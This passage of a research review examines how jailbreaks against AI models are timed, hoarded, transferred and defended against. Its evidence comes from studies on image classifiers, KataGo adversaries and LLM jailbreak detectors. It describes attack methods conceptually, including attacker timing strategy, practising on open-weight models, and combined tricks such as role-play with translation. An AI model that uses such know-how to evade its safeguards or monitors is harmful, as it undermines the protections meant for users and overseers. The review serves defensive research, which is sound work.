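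Attackers don't know the half-life of their jailbreaks, but they can time an attack well without knowing it. If the true half-life is 12 months, waiting anywhere from 6 to 24 months gets them more than 85% of the best possible value. Uncertainty can even make it worth waiting longer. If the half-life is equally likely to be 3 months or 21, the best delay is about two years, because a jailbreak that survives the first few months probably has the longer half-life.

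In the model, the half-life and the speed of progress are also unrelated, which is doubtful. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If saved jailbreaks also fade this way as targets improve, faster progress shortens their half-life as well as raising their value. However, a jailbreak written by a person may not behave like one written by a weaker model.

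The weakest assumption is that attackers are patient, because they lose funding, change jobs and get arrested. If an attacker has an even chance of quitting or being stopped within a year, the effective half-life falls from 12 months to 6, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about 4. A mild preference for early rewards has a smaller effect. If the attacker discounts future rewards by 10% a year, the best delay is still nearly 11 months.

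### Whether fast patching draws attacks out

Under the formula, if a developer could push the half-life below three months, most attackers would gain nothing by waiting, and their jailbreaks would come to light while the stakes were still fairly low. Faster patching could help achieve this, but only if the patches also stop jailbreaks that nobody has used yet. Blocking a jailbreak after someone has used it doesn't shorten the life of one that an attacker is keeping secret.

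An older model of the same decision separates the two effects. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, considered a government that has found a way into another country's computers. They define *persistence*, P, as the chance that the method will still work next year if the government doesn't use it, and *stealth*, S, as the chance that it will still work if the government does. Each year the government sees how much is at stake and attacks if the stakes reach a threshold of its choosing. Let q be the share of years that reach the threshold, G the average gain in those years, and w the value today of a dollar next year. The value of the method, V, is then

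V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

which gives

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a six-sided die sets the stakes each year, and w is 0.9. When persistence and stealth are both 80%, using the method doesn't reduce its chance of surviving the year, so the best policy is to attack every year. When stealth falls to 10%, the best policy is to attack only when the stakes are at least 3. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it is best to attack only at 16 or 32. Lower persistence reduces the best threshold. With stealth fixed at half of persistence, the threshold is 4 when an unused method is certain to survive the year, and 1 when it has only a 10% chance.

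Faster repair of known jailbreaks lowers stealth, and so should make attackers more selective about when to use their best ones. OpenAI's "time to patching a new known jailbreak" measures the speed of this repair. Fast patching limits the damage from each attack but gives hoarders no reason to use their jailbreaks sooner, and may give them a reason to wait. To lower persistence, a developer has to break jailbreaks it has never seen, for example by rebuilding its classifiers or hiring experts to search for flaws. Early release may also lower persistence. Axelrod and Iliev argue that a bigger market for software flaws makes owners use theirs sooner, because somebody else is more likely to find the same flaw. A crowd of hobbyists should have the same effect on any jailbreak they are able to find.

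Governments don't always follow the model. Axelrod and Iliev discuss China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in new sources of supply, so China had used up a lasting advantage on a fairly small matter. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, fits the model better. It relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, and its makers used it promptly. But four hand-picked cases are a weak test of the model, and its quantities are hard to measure. Paulson and Griffin responded in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* with a model that needs fewer of these quantities.

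### Who is missing from the sample

Axelrod and Iliev also predict which attackers will not wait. When the stakes are the same every year, as they roughly are for someone selling stolen credit card details, the best policy is to attack as soon and as often as possible. People who post jailbreaks to impress others have even less reason to keep them secret. Attackers have the most reason to wait when they expect a few occasions to matter far more than the rest, as states preparing for a crisis do. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

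Ordinary criminals also leave gaps in the sample, in their case because they avoid unnecessary work. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) observed that mass attacks on the web use only about 100 of some 50,000 known software vulnerabilities. Building a new attack takes a lot of work up front, so they predicted that mass attackers would keep using an old one until it was no longer profitable, choose easy vulnerabilities, and rarely attack a second weakness in the same version of a program. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec matched these predictions. If jailbreakers are similar, few will look for a new method while a public one still works. Patching the public one should then lead them to use the next easiest, where defenders can see it, as the case for early deployment assumes. This process stops when the next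 method is too much work and the attackers move to a less protected product.

None of this proves that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* calls it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are hoarding them, by analogy with stockpiles of software flaws, but gives no direct evidence. A successful hoard would leave little evidence anyway. One sign would be a burst of sophisticated, unfamiliar attacks soon after the release of a much more capable model, but these could also come from skilled groups that had only just become interested.

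### What early release teaches attackers

Attackers can also learn from early release. From early 2023 until 2024, a website called JailbreakChat collected universal jailbreaks from the public. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), users uploaded prompts and voted on whether they worked, and the site listed the most popular first. A visitor needed no skill beyond copying and pasting. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues) proposes automating the choice of jailbreak with a *bandit algorithm*, which tries many options and gradually shifts towards those that succeed. A novice could use it to find which public jailbreak works best on a particular model.

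More skilled attackers can practise on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model sees none of this practice, including failed attempts that might have warned it. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), Matt Fredrikson, head of the security company Gray Swan AI, described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that worked directly on the most advanced systems.

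*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some attacks carry over from one model to another and others don't. Two models can give identical answers but represent information differently inside, as if one had rotated the other's coordinates at random. An attack written as text works equally well on both, because both receive the same text. An attack that directly alters the first model's internal numbers will usually do little to the second. On average, its effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is just over 1%.

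Real models are not identical, so text attacks carry over less reliably than in this idealised case. Gupta and colleagues optimised text attacks on pairs of models that handle both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across those models, and was often higher when they were built on the same family of language model. An attacker who practises on open-weight models may therefore need several attempts against the real target. Only part of the risk from this kind of practice comes from early release, since a company that kept its own model private would still face attackers who had practised on other people's. But they can't easily use those other models to practise against the company's own classifiers and monitoring.

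Defenders can read the public archives too. Piet and colleagues used saved copies of JailbreakChat to build and test a jailbreak detector that retrains itself every week, and a developer can use the votes on such a site to decide which prompts to block first. *Do Anything Now* (2023) sorted jailbreak prompts found online into 131 related groups, about 91% of which had fewer than nine prompts. A developer could deal with the few large groups quickly, but the many small ones would take more work. An attacker who tries one public jailbreak after another on a live system also leaves traces. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares activity across user accounts. They found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks because attackers reused variants of the same attack.

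But defenders may see an attack later than the people who use it. In *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on the chat platform Discord, where users can improve them together before they reach the formal collections that some defenders watch. Success rates were low, at 2.8% for attacks from Discord, 2.1% for the forum Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Publicity may also do less harm than expected. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which even badly timed disclosures of software flaws did not seem to increase the volume of attacks. That may not hold for jailbreaks, since copying a prompt takes much less work than turning a software flaw into a usable attack.

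### Which side learns faster

The largest body of evidence favours the defenders. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, gathered 2.2 million chatbot conversations and analysed about 104,000 of them in detail. They measured complexity in a dozen ways, including vocabulary, predictability and how far the text could be compressed. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even among people who had come to a hacking conference to break models. In the dataset covering the longest period, the attempts grew no more complex or toxic over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that everyday users are "stuck" at a certain level and that defenders can outpace them.

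This evidence is good for rude requests but much weaker for dangerous ones. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt when software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success when it rated the reply as toxic too. A polite, well-disguised request for help with a weapon would have counted as normal conversation. The improvement also came in a single step, which the researchers attribute to a model update, so it doesn't show a steady rate of learning. They acknowledge that more capable people could develop sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople then copy, and call the current balance fragile.

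Expert attackers have kept up so far, though their work has become much harder. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the second took more than seven hours. The team had still found a jailbreak for every model it had tried. Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. The improvement is uneven, since one model withstood the team for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Over two years, his team built more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved. The team reports what it finds, so developers can learn from its attacks in a way they can't from attackers who keep theirs secret.

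## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

In an experiment, researchers choose which attacks a model trains on and which it faces afterwards, so they can tell a better defence from a change in who is attacking. That is hard to do from records of real attacks. The earliest controlled tests of whether protection carries over to attacks a model wasn't trained on used image classifiers, and a later series used programs that play the board game Go.

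### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a contest between an attacker and a developer:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the numbers that make up the classifier. The attacker picks an alteration δ from the allowed set S to maximise the loss L. The developer picks θ to minimise the average of that worst-case loss over all pictures (the E). Mathematicians call this a *minimax* problem.

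The set S usually contains every alteration up to a certain size, called the *perturbation budget*, ε. In the most common version, ℓ∞, the attacker may change every colour value in the picture by up to ε. A typical budget is 8/255, which is eight steps on a 255-step scale and which a person would hardly notice. Another version, ℓ2, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

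Even a worst-case loss of zero would protect only against attacks in S. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers train against the worst alterations that a particular attack finds. Hardening can therefore fail if the real attacker uses a different kind of alteration or searches better among alterations of the same kind.

Mądry and colleagues trained against *projected gradient descent*, an attack that takes many small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and moves back within the budget whenever it goes over. The protection remained effective against longer searches. A classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 40-step attacks, was right on 93.2% of pictures under a 40-step attack and still on 89.3% when the attacker did 50 times as much computation. But accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's budget was a little larger than the one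 in training. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the classifier was right on 87.3% of unaltered pictures but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

### From one type of attack to another

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues hardened classifiers of larger photographs against one type of attack at a time. The five types were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 (a limit on the sum of all the changes), alterations to the compressed JPEG form of a picture, and elastic deformation, which bends the picture slightly. They tested the classifiers against all five types at six or seven budgets each, 32 attacks in total.

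Training against large elastic deformations generally made classifiers more accurate under those deformations but less accurate under every other type of attack. Training against ℓ2 had much better side effects. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under the other four types. To show how easily a test can mislead, Kang and colleagues deliberately chose budget ranges that didn't match in strength, which made ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they had in the full experiment.

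*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports results for CIFAR-10 classifiers each trained on one type of attack. One type, the spatial attack, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

| Trained against | Accuracy with no attack | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ2 attack | Under spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
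| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

A developer who tested the ℓ∞ classifier only against ℓ∞ attacks would expect it to be right about half the time, but under spatial attacks it is right less than 5% of the time, worse than random guessing among ten classes. Training on spatial attacks gave almost no protection against the other two types of attack.

The ℓ2 classifier did much better, keeping 39.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which it wasn't trained against. Neither set of allowed alterations contains the other. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 would exceed the ℓ2 budget in this test, while an attacker could change a single value completely within the ℓ2 budget but not the ℓ∞ one. So protection can carry over to a partly different set of attacks, but how much depends on which attack the developer trained against.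 A company that relies on the public for its attacks can't choose the kind of attack it has to train against.

Later work made classifiers much better at resisting the attacks they train on. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer classifier that had trained against ℓ∞ attacks using computer-generated pictures. It classified 70.9% of pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attack, but only 2.9% under spatial attack, which it had not trained against. That is about 20 points better than the older classifier under ℓ∞ attack and no better under spatial attack, though the comparison is rough because the two networks differ.

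### Training against a weak attack

Because many-step attacks are slow to compute, some developers tried training against an attack that takes a single large step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that a classifier can do well in this training without becoming robust, just by making the one-step attack work badly. In the classifiers tested, the loss had become sharply curved around each picture, so a single step in the direction that looked worst did little damage. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could reach on an ordinary classifier, but only 7% on the hardened one.

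An attacker could fool the hardened classifier more often by computing the one-step attack on a different, undefended model. The hardened classifier made errors on 36.3% of pictures attacked this way, compared with 26.6% when the researchers computed the attack on the classifier itself. A test that used only attacks computed on the hardened model would have missed the more effective attack.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a training run in which accuracy under a one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% around the 23rd pass through the training images. Accuracy under a many-step attack with the same perturbation budget fell from 40.1% to zero. A developer who tested only the one-step attack would have thought the defence had improved, when it had stopped working against the stronger attack.

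Training against a weak attack can still protect against a strong one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made a small random change to each picture before taking the single step. Accuracy under a strong many-step attack rose from zero to between 44% and 46%, about what Mądry and colleagues had achieved with far more computation. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the fix worked for budgets up to 9/255, while at 10/255 accuracy was zero again.

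The two teams disagreed about why the random change helped. Wong and colleagues thought it made the training attacks more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a classifier on ten-step attacks limited to the most extreme alterations, the only kind that the plain one-step attack produces. Its accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for a classifier trained on unrestricted ten-step attacks, so variety made no difference here. They think the random change helps because it makes the alterations smaller on average, and a single step approximates the worst alteration better over a short distance. When they added a penalty that kept single steps accurate, the collapse didn't happen.

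Training on a weak attack therefore protects against a strong one when the weak attack is nearly as good at finding the worst case, and the developer needs a strong attack to check whether it is. Tramèr and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers trained on attacks computed on several other models. Such a classifier has limited error under a future attack of this kind if the new attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than those in training. One of their classifiers won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attacks came from other entrants. The case for early deployment depends on protection against much stronger attackers, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

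### Defences designed for unseen attacks

To avoid depending on particular attacks, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier against any alteration too small for a person to notice, using a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. They tested it against an attacker who could use whichever of five attack types worked best on each picture. The classifier had trained on none of the five and was right 32.5% of the time. Classifiers trained against only ℓ∞ or only ℓ2 attacks were right 0.5% and 12.3% of the time, respectively.

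This is real transfer, and it came from defining the threat broadly instead of collecting more examples of a narrow one. The broader definition lowered accuracy somewhat against familiar attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, a classifier of this type reached 30.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, well below the specialist's 49.0%, but 46.4% under spatial attack. Its protection also depends on how the attacker measures visible difference. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that such classifiers are highly vulnerable to attacks that measure it with a different neural network.

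Nie and colleagues took another approach, *diffusion purification*, which needs no examples of attacks. Their system, DiffPure, adds random noise to each incoming picture to drown out any alteration. It then cleans the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They reported accuracies of 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and spatial attacks, each apparently higher than that of the classifier specialized for that attack.

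Those figures depended on how well the researchers could attack their own system. A strong attack has to calculate how each pixel affects the final answer through dozens of cleaning steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether it was the best way to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a stronger method and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests insufficient. Chen and colleagues did the full calculation and measured accuracy of at most 44.5% under ℓ∞ attack and 12.9% under spatial attack. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for one version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, an attack that another team designed in 2025 specifically to beat this type of defence.

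The defence had hardly changed in those years, but the attacks had improved. The perceptual classifiers held up better, at least under spatial attack, where Chen and colleagues still measured 39.7% accuracy. They also built a classifier from a diffusion model and reported 75.7% under ℓ∞ attack and 89.5% under spatial attack, again without training on either. This may be the best result for transfer to unseen image attacks, but DiffPure's first results also looked very good before the attacks improved. Similar purifiers now exist for text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, found no published adaptive attack that had broken the two main ones, and described such an attack as a straightforward extension that nobody had yet carried out.

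### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent, or *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

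The adversary first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against the new version.

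An adversary trained against the repaired version found a different and more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training the adversary to use this *cyclic attack* took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

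KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. Most were presumably trying to improve at Go, not to break the program. Still, three years of wide use had not exposed a flaw that a skilled person can exploit without a computer, so a developer can't assume that release alone will reveal such flaws.

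In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as its original training. It won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring but in a slightly different way. KataGo's new training had increased the compute needed to beat it, and the researchers thought that much more training on cyclic positions might eventually make the attack impractical.

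### Three defences tested in 2024

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained adversaries, and all three failed. One was KataGo's training on cyclic positions, which had by then run for another seven months. A new adversary, trained with 6% as much compute as the December 2023 version of KataGo, beat that version in 91% of games. It used a "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, but a retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo's developers then added examples of both attacks to the training, but another cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

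The researchers also tried a more thorough defence, a nine-round arms race in which they repeatedly trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against. But the adversary from the last round, which it had not trained against, won 90% of games using 26% of the defended program's compute. An adversary from outside the arms race won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the defended program's compute.

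The arms race did make KataGo harder to beat when it had time to search. The last adversary's win rate dropped to 42% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, the outsider won only 4% of games, while the original cyclic adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. These are large improvements, but KataGo still loses almost half its games to the last adversary, which has little general skill.

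The researchers also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a *vision transformer*, to test whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness. When the new program searched 65,536 positions per move, it lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary retrained against it. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. The flaw therefore persisted despite a new design and newly trained weights. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, the training method used for both programs.

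Human players find the many versions of the cyclic attack similar and about equally easy to stop. The hardened programs seem to have learned to stop particular versions rather than the attack in general. In terms of Dai and colleagues' theory, small changes to the ring may have caused large changes in its features.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. Early release could help, because the public would find attacks without using the developer's compute. It would help much less if most of those attacks were variations on tricks the developer already knew, as most attacks in the arms race were.

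### How a chat service differs

In these experiments, the researchers keep the defended model fixed and change the attack, so they can attribute a drop in a classifier's accuracy or a rise in a Go program's losses to the change in attack. A company that sees more jailbreaks after a release can't tell as easily whether the attackers have improved, the users have changed or the new model is weaker.

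In some ways, the experiments favour attackers more than a chat service does. The attacker on an image classifier often knows all the network's parameters, and the Go adversaries could practise against a frozen copy for as long as their budget allowed. A company running a chat service can watch for repeated failed attempts, suspend accounts and change its defences while an attacker is still practising. Tseng and colleagues suggest such a defence for Go, in which the program would keep updating as adversaries learn. A single wrong label also counts as a success against a classifier, while someone trying to build a weapon would need many useful and correct answers.

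In other ways the experiments are easier on the defender. An image attacker has to stay within the budget and a Go player has to make legal moves, but a chatbot's users can write anything. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender: the programs play far better than humans, each turn offers limited options, and resisting an opponent is already the aim of the game. A Go program also has no honest users to turn away by mistake.

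## Experiments that train language models on known jailbreaks and test new ones

No fixed set of rules defines what counts as an attack on a language model, so researchers have to decide how new a test attack should be. It may be a reworded version of a known jailbreak, an unfamiliar kind of trick, or a request spread over a conversation when every attack in training was a single message. Defences trained on known jailbreaks usually stop similar ones, but their protection against less similar attacks ranges from almost complete to almost none.

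### Ten months of public jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues tested whether a defence against one month's public jailbreaks still works on jailbreaks from later months. Their dataset holds about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated from February to December 2023. Each jailbreak combines an *exploit*, the wording meant to get past the safeguards, with a *payload*, the harmful request itself. The researchers collected 900 of the jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten exploits for each day from a set of 76 found in saved copies of JailbreakChat. About half the draws imitated novices, who choose exploits in proportion to their votes, and half imitated experienced users, who choose whatever is gaining votes fastest.

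A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on everything it had received so far, with its own past judgements as the labels, cut the misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. Retraining with correct labels from people did no better.

Self-labelling worked because public jailbreaks changed slowly. Most new ones resembled jailbreaks the detector could already catch, so it labelled them correctly and learned from them. But the method needs enough human labels at the start. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a detector given only one week of human labels and then retrained monthly on its own labels caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% without retraining and 99.8% with human labels throughout.

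The simulation probably makes the detector look somewhat better than it is. Popular exploits keep appearing in the samples for months, so the later tests mix new exploits with familiar ones, and the miss rate on the new ones alone may be higher than the average. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, and they left out conversations and computer-generated attacks. Their 0.3% miss rate therefore applies to people who copy jailbreaks from a website.

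The team separately tested two kinds of computer-generated attack that the dataset lacks: GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to a request, and AutoDAN, which uses a different automatic search. Ten months of weekly retraining on human-written jailbreaks had helped the detector very little against either. It caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that got a harmful answer.

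A second system, called *active monitoring*, did better by checking what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the exploit from the payload, attaches the exploit to ten other harmful requests, and counts how many kinds of harm the model will help with. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. On ordinary jailbreaks it was worse than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of successful ones at a 1% false alarm rate. Laidlaw and colleagues' image classifiers had benefited from a similarly broad definition of the threat. But the monitor runs only after a model has produced a harmful answer, and Piet and colleagues suggest it for surveillance rather than blocking, so it would mainly help against the second use of a jailbreak.

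### One example of each attack

A company may see only a handful of examples of a new jailbreak before it has to respond. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defences that were given one successful example of each of six published types of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to train a *guard*, a safety classifier that checks incoming prompts. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks made in the same way as the examples. For variants, such as attacks that hid the request in a different code from the one in the example, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

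Much of the retrained guard's protection came from the imitations. Without them, attacks of both sorts succeeded about 12% of the time, and with them about 1.3%. The researchers also tried a simpler defence, a list of text patterns to block. It improved nearly as quickly as the guard against attacks made in the same way as the known examples, but it lost much more of its protection against the variants. The two filters in the earlier theoretical example had the same difference.

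Peng and colleagues tested the guard only on variants of attack types it had been trained on. The factor of 15 is therefore good evidence of transfer within a type of attack, but no evidence of transfer between types. They also warn that attackers who learn how the defence works may design new attacks to evade it.

The rapid response paper says the method works best when each failure does little harm, which is close to the argument for early deployment. It also says a lot depends on whether people try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before they use it for something dangerous. Hobbyists probably do, but attackers who hoard their jailbreaks would not.

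### Old skills in new combinations

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly built from old parts, which would let a developer prepare for attacks that nobody has written yet. To test this, Dabas and colleagues split jailbreaks by date, compile a dictionary of the skills used in the earlier ones, and check whether combinations of those skills account for the later ones.

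A later jailbreak that can't be described as a combination of earlier skills would count against the hypothesis. This test is easy to pass if the skills are described vaguely, since "disguise the request" fits nearly every jailbreak. A stricter test is to train a model on combinations of old skills, then compare how well it resists later attacks with how well it resists new combinations of the old skills. If it did much worse on the later attacks, the hypothesis would be of little use to a defender, even if a person could still describe those attacks in terms of the old skills. Published attacks may also fit the hypothesis better than secret ones would, because researchers build on one another's papers and an attacker working in secret may not.

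An experiment in *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some support. The researchers first taught an attacking model 20 ways of rewriting a harmful request, then rewarded it for getting past a defended model. The attacking model began to combine methods, for example by giving the defended model a role to play and also translating the request into French. However, a model that starts with 20 methods is more likely to combine them than to invent a new one.

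*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) provides contrary evidence using *probes*, small programs that read a language model's internal numbers and predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. The features that mattered were specific to each type of attack and each model. Two jailbreaks that a person would describe the same way may therefore have very different features, in which case Dai and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect protection against one to carry over to the other.

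A defence might avoid the problem by learning to recognise the forbidden request instead of the trick. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, the defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written and computer-generated jailbreaks to the training raised this only to 96.6%, while training on human-written ones alone gave 98.3%. The over-refusal rate was 10% to 11% each time. This is some of the best evidence that protection can carry over between types of attack, although one type can succeed much more often than the rest without changing the average much.

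*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found large differences of this kind. One guard let through 3% of attempts by a genetic search, a program that mutates prompts and keeps the most successful. It let through about 19% when a language model wrote the attacks, even though the language model tried a median of 24 prompts per harmful request and the genetic search tried 720. Another defence, an added instruction that encourages refusal, had the opposite weakness. The genetic search beat it 75% of the time, and the language model beat it 7% of the time. A developer who tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard because of its 3% rate.

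### Training an attacker and a defender together

The combinations of tricks in *MAGIC* came from an arms race like the one between Go programs. Wen and colleagues alternately trained the attacker to get harmful answers and the defender to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. They proved that if this game reaches a certain kind of equilibrium, every answer the defender gives is safe, provided a safe refusal is always available. But the equilibrium requires the best possible reply to every prompt, including those that never came up in training, so the theorem assumes the transfer to new prompts that a developer would want to establish. The researchers say large models generally can't reach the exact equilibrium, and the training in *MAGIC* only approximates it.

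The defence cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests from WildGuardTest, a standard test set, against a Qwen2.5 model from 36.5% to 2.3%. The same program judged the answers and supplied the rewards during training, which may have made the defence look better than it was. Wen and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o, for five automatic attacks run directly against the defended model, and the improvements were smaller.

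| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% |

The defender had not trained against any of these programs, so some protection did carry over, but how much depended heavily on the attack. GCG's success rate fell by about three-quarters and AutoDAN-Turbo's by about a quarter.

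It is less clear that the arms race itself produced the protection. On another set of disguised requests, a defender trained against a frozen attacker complied 12.7% of the time, while the defender from the full arms race complied 19.8% of the time. The arms race helped more with harmless requests. Its defender answered 94.5% of them in one test, against 81.2% for the defender trained against the frozen attacker. A third defender, trained only on undisguised harmful requests, also complied with disguised ones 12.7% of the time, but it answered only about half of a set of harmless requests worded like attacks.

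### Human attackers before and after training

Automatic attacks are easy to repeat, but people are better at noticing what a defence has overlooked. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured how long people needed to beat a defence before and after adversarial training. The team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used harm to fictional characters as a safe stand-in for catastrophe. One model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was harmed.

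The classifier went through three rounds of training on attacks. Contractors wrote the first set of attacks by hand, a language model paraphrased those to make the second, and contractors wrote the third using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Before this training, contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure without the tool and 13 minutes with it. Afterwards they needed 44 and 26 minutes. They could check the classifier's score as they worked, so they were adapting to the defence, though they didn't know which version they were attacking.

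Training on the handwritten attacks and paraphrases already made tool-assisted attacks slower to find, so some protection carried over from one form of attack to another. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of its remaining flaws had been there from the beginning. In the flaw-discovery model, this means training had removed some of the easier flaws and left harder ones in place.

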